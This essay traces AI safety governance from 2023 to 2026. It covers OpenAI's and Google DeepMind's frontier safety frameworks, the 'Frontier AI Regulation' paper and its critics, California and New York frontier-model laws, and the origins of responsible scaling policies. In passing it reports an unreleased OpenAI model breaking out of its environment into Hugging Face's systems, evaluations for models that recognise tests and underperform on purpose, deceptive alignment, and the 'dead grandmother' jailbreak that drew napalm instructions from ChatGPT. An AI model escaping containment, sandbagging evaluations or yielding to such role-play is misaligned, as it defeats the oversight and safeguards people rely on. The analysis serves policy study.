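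The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, uses two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, reaching High in biology and chemistry triggers security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if OpenAI releases the model, but OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also begun to rewrite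 its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it was still rating new models in the three categories of the 2025 version. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement.

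It is also uncertain whether OpenAI kept the separate testing group that the 2023 authors had suggested. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What became of the nine capabilities

Here is how the nine capabilities compare with what each company tracked in 2026. OpenAI sets thresholds and safeguards for its "tracked categories" but not for the "research categories" it also studies.

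| Capability in the 2023 paper | OpenAI (version of April 2025) | Google (version of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Tracked | Critical level |
| Deception | Not tracked; related research categories | Partly, as "stealth" |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Critical level, marked exploratory |
| Political strategy | Absent | Absent |
| Weapons acquisition | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological research only | Critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
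| Long-horizon planning | Research category | No level of its own |
| AI development | Tracked as AI self-improvement | Two critical levels |
| Situational awareness | Not tracked | Lower "tracked" level, together with stealth |
| Self-proliferation | Research category | No level of its own |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept cyberattacks, weapons and AI development, and neither took up political strategy. They disagreed about persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported, but Google describes research on the subject as nascent.

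OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger explain some of its omissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Political influence and persuasion fit several of these criteria poorly because their harm builds up slowly and is hard to measure. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This roughly matches the first half of the May 2023 paper's definition of "extreme" but omits the half about social and political order. Tracking only measurable dangers is defensible, but it excludes dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to invest in measuring those.

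What happened to self-proliferation is more surprising, since ARC had tested it more than any other capability. Google DeepMind (2024) included "autonomy", which meant something very like self-proliferation, among the four domains in the first version of its framework, but had dropped it by 2026. Google still covers some of the danger. Its level for stealth and situational awareness applies when a model can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, and its security measures are meant to stop a model from copying itself out. OpenAI kept self-proliferation as a subject for research, but by August 2026 one of its models had broken out of its local environment, which is the first thing the 2023 definition of self-proliferation mentions.

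The companies were also slower to adopt alignment evaluations than capability tests. Google DeepMind's first framework was mainly about what models could do. The second version, Google DeepMind (2025), added an approach to deceptive alignment, meaning models that hide their real goals. Google can now accept a model that reaches the stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is a sensible use of alignment evaluations if they work, but *Model evaluation for extreme risks* predicted that they would be the hardest tests to trust. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed in them, so the company evidently takes the problem seriously.

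### The approval that stayed optional

Shevlane and colleagues were firm about what developers should do themselves but tentative about what others might require of them. They wrote that developers "should" invest in tests, write internal policies and give outside researchers access, while policymakers "could" mandate external audits. In a mature system of governance, the decision to go ahead with a risky training run "could require approval from an external model auditor or regulator".

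Neither OpenAI nor Google has accepted that last suggestion, and there is no sign that any other leading developer has. Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", and its own governance function decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the 2026 version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

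Google's rules are also weakest for training, the stage that "Model evaluation for extreme risks" puts first. When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires safeguards against harmful use before external release and, for AI research capabilities, before high-risk internal use, but not for further development. To continue training, Google needs only adequate security for the model's weights, and it may judge that security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

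Outsiders take part as testers. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This is more outside testing than GPT-4 received. But testers only supply evidence, and the company decides what to do about it. Google made its own decision to keep Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, a restriction reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

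OpenAI has come closest to what the 2023 paper recommended on training. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop training when test results and incidents alarm it, but weaker evidence that the framework made it stop, since OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework and decided for itself when to pause and what would justify resuming.

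In September OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had asked for a training risk assessment at the same point and suggested that someone outside the company might have to approve the run.

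## Frontier AI Regulation, July 2023

Two months after the paper on model evaluation, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies' own rules would not be enough for the most capable models. They wrote that governments would have to set standards, collect information and enforce compliance, perhaps by requiring companies to get a licence.

### Three problems with the most capable models

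*Frontier AI Regulation* covers only foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The word "could" matters because regulators would have to act before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. According to the paper, no existing model was that dangerous in July 2023, but the next generation might be. The paper leaves out narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic compounds, because their builders know what they are for and more targeted laws can deal with them.

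The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Average performance rises fairly smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the problem remains even if they are gradual, because people also discover abilities after release. In a January 2024 Lawfare article, Anderljung and Korinek, who helped write the paper, noted that researchers had had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone found that it reasons better when told to think step by step.

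The *deployment safety problem* is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is on sale. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Better refusals would solve only part of the problem, because the harm often depends on how customers use the output, which the developer can't see. For example, a customer could use a persuasive paragraph as ordinary advertising or as disinformation.

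The *proliferation problem* is that models spread. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A month later a Stanford team used LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT for under $600. Thieves could also steal a model before its developer releases it.

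The problems make one another worse. If a developer publishes a model's weights and somebody later finds that the model can help design a pathogen, nobody can take the weights back. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore argues against relying only on rules for particular uses, such as AI in hospitals or power stations, because those rules would not reach a criminal with a copy of the model at home.

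### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards that includes academics, ethicists and consumer representatives as well as companies. Some of the standards might later become law. The second is giving regulators visibility into what developers are building. Companies could disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors could inspect them, and the law could protect employees who report dangers.

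The third is compliance, for which the paper offers a range of options. The mildest is voluntary certification, which the authors thought would probably not be enough. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can demand information, publicly name offenders, fine them and, in bad cases, shut them out of the market. The strictest is licensing, the only option that requires a company to get the government's approval before it acts.

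A licence could apply to deployment, as when a drug company must prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, or to development, which is less common. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested considering development licences because thieves can steal a model before release, and because companies test and use models internally well before they sell them. It cited as precedents American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, which must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

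"Frontier AI Regulation" says licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. It says licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. It also warns against regulating before there are good tests to base the rules on, and against relying on regulators with too little expertise to stand up to the companies.

Proposals to license AI predate *Frontier AI Regulation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The paper itself quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, calling for a licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* elaborated on the idea by separating the two kinds of licence, finding precedents for each and setting out the conditions under which either would make sense.

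The paper also proposes initial safety standards. Developers would assess whether each model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what people intend, and bring in outside experts to check. They would then decide how to release the model based on its assessed risk, and repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for instance every three months.

The release rule has four levels, each with a hypothetical example. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions needs no special restrictions. An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person does, but produces no new ideas, needs careful monitoring for perhaps a year. One that could help design vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards such as identity checks on customers. One that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be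 released at all, and the developer should consider deleting it.

These standards were the least controversial part of the paper. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 98% agreed that leading labs should assess risks before releasing a model, and 98% agreed that labs should have outsiders audit and attack their models. On the practice reading, much of this had already begun inside the labs. For example, the paper says a capability should count as dangerous only if the model adds to what people could already do without it, and notes that OpenAI had used this approach to assess GPT-4.

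### Who wrote it

Eight of the 24 authors list an affiliation with a developer. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list OpenAI, though Hadfield was also a professor at the University of Toronto. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit, lists only Harvard, but according to a note, he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

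About a third of the authors worked at developers, compared with 13 of 21 in May. However, according to the notes on contributions, two of the three people credited with writing, Leung and O'Keefe, were at OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Barnhart, the economist Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone were credited with editing and convening. Both corresponding authors, Anderljung and Korinek, worked outside the labs. The share of authors from developers therefore understates OpenAI's role, and the corresponding authors' affiliations don't show it at all.

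The biographies for GovAI's webinar *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, held that summer, list O'Keefe as both an OpenAI research scientist and a GovAI research affiliate. Seven people co-wrote both the May and July papers: Anderljung, Leung, Whittlestone, Ho, Shahar Avin, Noam Kolt and Divya Siddarth. Four more of the May authors, including Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, are thanked in the July paper for comments, so more than half of the May authors had some part in it.

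The note on the first page also states that an author need not agree with every claim and that no employer is endorsing the paper. The authors meant this, since their closing list of uncertainties includes points on which they disagreed. But OpenAI posted the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its own website on 6 July 2023, labelled as a publication, so the company got credit for hosting a case for regulation without having to agree with it.

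### Critics who wanted more

Some readers who worried about AI catastrophe found the paper timid. One complained in an online review that it suggested licensing half-heartedly and never explained when a company should stop training a model. The reviewer also thought that fining offenders and publishing their names were hopeless remedies for a failure that might kill everyone.

Two authors replied, each speaking for himself. Justin Bullock, then at the University of Washington, agreed that the proposals were not ambitious and said they weren't meant to be. He said the aim was to find steps that academics, companies and nonprofits could agree on, and he thought it significant that such a mixed group had done so.

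Anderljung replied that he thought governments would need licensing or prior approval for deployment, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models. Cloud companies might have to check that large customers held a licence. He described this as "the more intense versions of what's proposed in the paper". He added that writing with many co-authors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations, but he thought a broad coalition was worth it. He also thought that loud calls from industry for onerous regulation could be counterproductive, because people may suspect ulterior motives.

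Anderljung, the lead author, worked at a think tank and wanted more than the joint text asked for. That fits the suspicion that company employees weakened the paper, but it doesn't prove it, because he did not say who wanted weaker wording. It could have been an academic or one of the two authors from a law firm. His remark about ulterior motives is more relevant to credit. If a call for regulation is more persuasive when it doesn't come from industry, outside authors are valuable partly for their affiliations. An author list assembled for that reason will make a proposal look more independent than its drafting was.

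### Jeremy Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, the fast.ai researcher who had written about GPT-2 in 2019, made the opposite complaint four days after the paper came out. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that licensing would concentrate power so much that it could destroy the society it was meant to protect.

He argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a pen or a computer, and nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service. But the company's staff still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of everybody else.

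Howard thought that if AI became very powerful, nobody without access would accept being shut out. Large companies and governments would train their own models, which he estimated would cost roughly $100 million each, and others would obtain one by theft, bribery or blackmail. The most powerful technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, under a licensing board that might itself become the most powerful body in the world. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open-source models so that many more people could work on defences.

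Howard also pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. His essay began as a "red team" review of the paper, and Leung and Anderljung had given him drafts. He thanks Shavit, a co-author of the paper, for helping him strengthen the critique, and "Frontier AI Regulation" thanks Howard. Sharing drafts with a critic and crediting him is good practice, and it makes it harder to say that the authors never heard the objection.

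"Frontier AI Regulation" briefly admits in its limitations section that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new powers, and that rules written with industry's expertise could favour industry. In 2024 Anderljung and Korinek responded to the concern about concentration at more length. They argued that the rules would apply to only a handful of rich companies, and that governments could offset the effect by subsidising smaller developers' access to computing power and by using competition law.

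In a later online discussion, O'Keefe said that the authors should have written more about centralisation. He denied that they had ignored it, and pointed out that his first major publication in the field was about the risk of AI concentrating power. He thought Howard found it outrageous to make anyone ask permission to build a model. O'Keefe recalled that at the webinar the authors had asked Howard whether he would still want to open-source an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. Howard replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

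The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a freely available model. If attackers do, Howard's remedy makes things worse, and if defenders do, the paper's does. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed this as an open question, whereas Howard was confident of the answer. He also overstated the paper's proposal, which was for companies to sort models by risk and leave most of them alone, not to guarantee that no model could ever cause harm.

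Howard argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That premise has aged badly, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, which he wanted to avoid. His worry about insiders has held up better. In September 2026 Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public on safety grounds, so a company's staff can have a model that nobody else may use even where no law requires a licence.

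### How the word "frontier" spread

The paper's vocabulary spread faster than its proposals. On 26 July 2023, twenty days after it appeared, four companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government was planning an international summit on the risks of "frontier AI", which it held at Bletchley Park in November.

People soon disagreed about where the term "frontier AI" came from. Making Science Public (2023), a blog on science communication, records an exchange between two academics that October. Jack Stilgoe, who had hoped the summit would lead to regulation, complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors but was mostly by others.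 He understood that people had used the term earlier. Anderljung and Korinek later wrote that they and their co-authors had "introduced" it.

Both academics had a point, since most of the authors worked outside OpenAI but two of the three main writers worked there. Tracing the definition of frontier models is more useful, because it changed after the paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the companies' joint announcement, defines them as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Unlike the paper's definition, this one doesn't mention danger. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction to the event, describes them as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best ones at the time. This is much closer to the companies' wording than to the paper's, and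 the government acknowledged that it was building on definitions from "civil society and corporate actors".

A minority of the paper's authors had preferred to define frontier AI as AI that pushes the limits of capabilities, because a regulator could apply that definition without first deciding whether a model was dangerous. "Frontier AI Regulation" sets out this alternative next to the definition it adopted. The Forum and the government used something like the minority's version, so it would be too quick to conclude that industry captured the word "frontier".

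The definition matters less than the summit's focus, which was still on the dangers that the paper emphasised, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, says that much of this focus draws on the July paper. Hooker and Irene Solaiman, who is thanked in the paper, also sat on the expert panel that commented on *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper written for the summit. But people in Britain had such concerns much earlier. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, date them from around 2012, when DeepMind's progress began to worry people. The paper probably contributed more to the summit's use of the term "frontier AI" than to its choice of subject.

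*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observes that the label "frontier" suggests discovery, has been well received in Washington, and might make the people who use it seem more sympathetic to industry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats these as competing terms for much the same thing, and stresses that a law can't work unless it defines the one it uses.

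American state legislators adopted the term "frontier model" and defined it with a numerical threshold. An appendix to "Frontier AI Regulation" had suggested, as one simple option, covering any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of total computing work. Biden's order used the same figure for its reporting rule, and California and New York also used it. "Frontier AI Regulation" had warned that a fixed threshold gets worse with time, because better methods let developers build stronger models with the same amount of computing, and had suggested lowering it as methods improve.

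### Disclosure became law and licensing did not

The Frontier Model Forum adopted the mildest parts of the proposal, promising to identify best practices, support research and share information with governments. Writing in Fortune, Confino (2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*) described it as a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. The companies had no power over anyone but themselves, and they did not call for enforcement in their announcement. *Paper launch*, published that month by Whittlestone's think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had argued that self-regulation would increasingly fall short.

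The British summit went no further in law. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* for it, a collection of safety practices that companies might follow, which describes itself as a point of reference and not as mandatory policy. Biden's order was stronger because it required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above the threshold, their security measures and their safety test results. Anderljung and Korinek welcomed the order but noted that it was unclear what the government could do to stop the release of a model it learned was dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

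California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

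The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

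| Proposal in the July 2023 paper | Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | UK summit, 2023 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | Voluntary best practices | Voluntary list of practices | Each company publishes its own framework | Each company publishes its own framework |
| Visibility for regulators | Voluntary information sharing | No legal duty | Release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Incident reports, oversight office |
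| Enforcement | None | None | Fines | Fines |
| Licence to deploy or develop | None | None | None | None |

The state laws contain the paper's second building block, since companies must disclose, and part of its third, since the state can fine them if they don't. Companies still write their own safety standards, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts and the public to help write common ones. Neither state requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

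It is uncertain how much credit the paper deserves for this. American financial regulators have used reporting duties, whistleblower protection and fines for decades, as *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges. The laws' use of both the term "frontier" and the paper's compute threshold is better evidence of its influence, although the threshold may have reached them through Biden's order. Disclosure was also the least opposed part of the programme. Even Howard wanted developers to publish how they built their models, which he compared to nutrition labels.

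### OpenAI and SB 1047

California had first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It did not require a licence, and roughly corresponds to the middle option in "Frontier AI Regulation", legal duties with an authority to enforce them.

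OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any of the bill's provisions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

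OpenAI's position is formally consistent with what its staff had written. *Frontier AI Regulation* leaves open which authority should regulate, its disclaimer says that it does not carry employers' endorsement, and Anderljung and Korinek had themselves proposed a federal body in January 2024. A company may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But the paper had also concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". In August 2024 no federal rule of comparable strength was close to passing, so opposing the state bill in practice meant favouring having no such rule.

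Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill, SB 1047. Kokotajlo had signed the May 2023 paper as OpenAI staff. Anthropic, another leading developer, asked for changes to SB 1047 and got many of them, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

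Altman proposed licences for the most powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023. When he testified again in May 2025, he agreed that requiring government approval before companies release such models would be disastrous.

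## Responsible scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities its current safeguards can handle and what it will do if a model exceeds those limits before better safeguards are ready. "Scaling" means making models more capable, usually by training them with more computing power. Unlike licensing, an RSP doesn't need a government to act, because the company sets its own limits.

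The evidence that the idea began outside the labs is stronger for RSPs than for staged release, structured access or frontier regulation. METR published the general idea, and Anthropic, the first developer to adopt such a policy, thanked METR for originating it. But one of Anthropic's founders later gave a different account of its origin, and one of the outsiders who had developed the idea later joined Anthropic and rewrote its policy.

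### The five parts of an RSP

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. It lists five components of a good policy, and one of its examples is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2023 someone with enough expertise could probably already make one. The fear was that a model would supply that expertise by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures.

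*Limits* are the observations that would show a model is too dangerous for the developer's current safeguards. For bioweapons, the limit might be that the model helps much more than a search engine and textbooks do. Anthropic (2023) used that comparison in its first policy.

*Protections* are the safeguards a developer needs before it goes past the limit. METR named two for this case. The developer must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, either by monitoring them or by training the model to refuse very reliably. It must also guard the model's weights well enough that nobody malicious can steal them, since a thief could get around those restrictions.

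*Evaluation* means testing often enough to catch a model before it crosses the limit. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It tried to design the tests to trigger while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the limit. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one round of tests could therefore increase its effective compute fourfold before the next round and still be below the limit.

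*Response* is what the developer does if a model crosses the limit before the protections are ready. In the bioweapon case, if users could still get help with a weapon, METR wanted the developer not to deploy the model, even internally. If thieves could steal the weights, METR wanted the developer to secure them as well as it could and stop building models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

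*Accountability* covers how outsiders can tell whether the company is following its policy, and how the company may change the policy. At Anthropic, a "Responsible Scaling Officer" would report to the board each quarter. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

METR hoped RSPs would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If dangerous capabilities are far off, an RSP restricts a company little, and if they are close, it requires the company to stop development. This depends on tests that can detect those capabilities, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the text to say more firmly that RSPs were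 no substitute for regulation, because readers had worried that METR saw them as one.

METR also addressed the possibility that cautious companies would stop scaling while reckless ones carried on. It suggested that developers include an escape clause in their policies. Under this clause, a developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it thought the risk from other companies' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

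### Who had the idea

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023. METR published its explanation of such policies a week later and cited Anthropic's announcement in a footnote. Anyone going only by publication dates would credit Anthropic.

In its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic described its commitments as written in the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for advice and collaboration. Anthropic gave ARC Evals more credit in the accompanying announcement, recognising its leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired Anthropic's approach.

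METR in turn credited "much of the intellectual content and design" to Christiano, who headed ARC, the nonprofit that ARC Evals then belonged to. It also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who had led the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter, who became METR's policy director, for help with framing and language. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 "to develop and pitch the basic idea". Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, dates the first formulation to early 2023 and attributes it to METR, with input from Christiano and other advisers.

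The accounts agree up to this point, but a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company released in December 2024, complicates the question of credit. Asked whose idea the RSP was, one founder, evidently the chief executive Dario Amodei, said that he and Christiano had first discussed it in late 2022. They began by asking whether to cap scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd because they would eventually remove it, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter safety measures.

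By this account, the central mechanism came out of a conversation between Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Christiano, the head of a nonprofit, before METR's work in 2023. Amodei said Anthropic had not led the project because he thought other companies would be more likely to adopt a scheme from a third party than one from a rival. Christiano then "went off and designed it", changing many of its features, while Anthropic worked on its own version.

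Amodei was speaking two years later, and he either got at least one thing wrong or was thinking of an earlier event. He remembered Anthropic announcing its policy within a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, but METR published its explanation after Anthropic's policy came out. Still, there is no strong reason to doubt that the conversation took place. It fits Anthropic's description of a framework that was still "being developed" when the company published its policy. It is also compatible with METR's acknowledgements, in which METR mentions a debt to many people who had worked on similar ideas.

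If Amodei is right about why a third party was used, the outside origin was partly a choice about presentation. Markus Anderljung had similarly said of *Frontier AI Regulation* that loud calls for regulation from industry might backfire. Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals in 2023 were probably sincere, but they are weaker evidence of ARC Evals' part than they look, because Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise it.

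The testing that RSPs depend on may also have begun partly inside a lab. In a comment on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a forum post with excerpts from a discussion among the company's founders, a former colleague of Beth Barnes and Jade Leung remembered dangerous capability evaluations as mostly Barnes and Leung's idea, from the spring of 2022. Leung was at OpenAI, and another commenter said Barnes founded what became METR that June. The colleague acknowledged that the idea might have come from Anthropic. These recollections are weak evidence, but they suggest that METR's founder brought part of the idea with her from a developer.

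METR's text therefore counts as an outside proposal on the authorship reading, although a developer published a full policy first. It clearly does not count as one on the ties reading. Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, as Dwarkesh Patel noted in a podcast interview with him, and by 2023 ARC was working with the big labs on when a model would be too unsafe to scale further. Karnofsky had personal ties to Anthropic's founders, which his foundation had disclosed when it made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

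METR gets more credit if responsible scaling is read as a practice. Before September 2023, no leading developer had published a policy that made further scaling conditional on tests and safeguards. That May, Shevlane and colleagues, including Christiano, had advised developers to delay or pause training if test results were worrying. The new element was deciding in advance what would make the company stop and what would let it resume. That idea probably came from Christiano and Amodei together, and Christiano, METR and Karnofsky did the most to make it something any company could adopt.

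### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy was stricter than METR's text in one important respect. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled on the American government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

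Anthropic then committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safeguards for the next level. It would manage its finances so it could afford a pause. If it found that a model had passed the next level during training, it would lock down the weights immediately, and its senior staff would consider deleting them.

Anthropic included a narrow exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments, and would make the case publicly as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary rival did not qualify. A footnote on measuring risk excludes other companies' language models from the baseline, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. The stated reason was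 to avoid a race to the bottom.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its responsible scaling policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs. He also argued that companies would find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones. He hoped governments would then turn the voluntary policies into law, because he thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most companies had agreed to a standard.

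One commenter on Hubinger's post complained that the commitments were vague, that the plan for ASL-4 amounted to asking for trust, and that both METR and Anthropic let a company break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful competitor. The last complaint was fair to METR's text but less so to Anthropic's, whose exception was for something much closer to a war. Another commenter objected that the name "responsible scaling policy" implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will.

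### From the first version to the third

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy well before it gave up the promise to pause. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the steps. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

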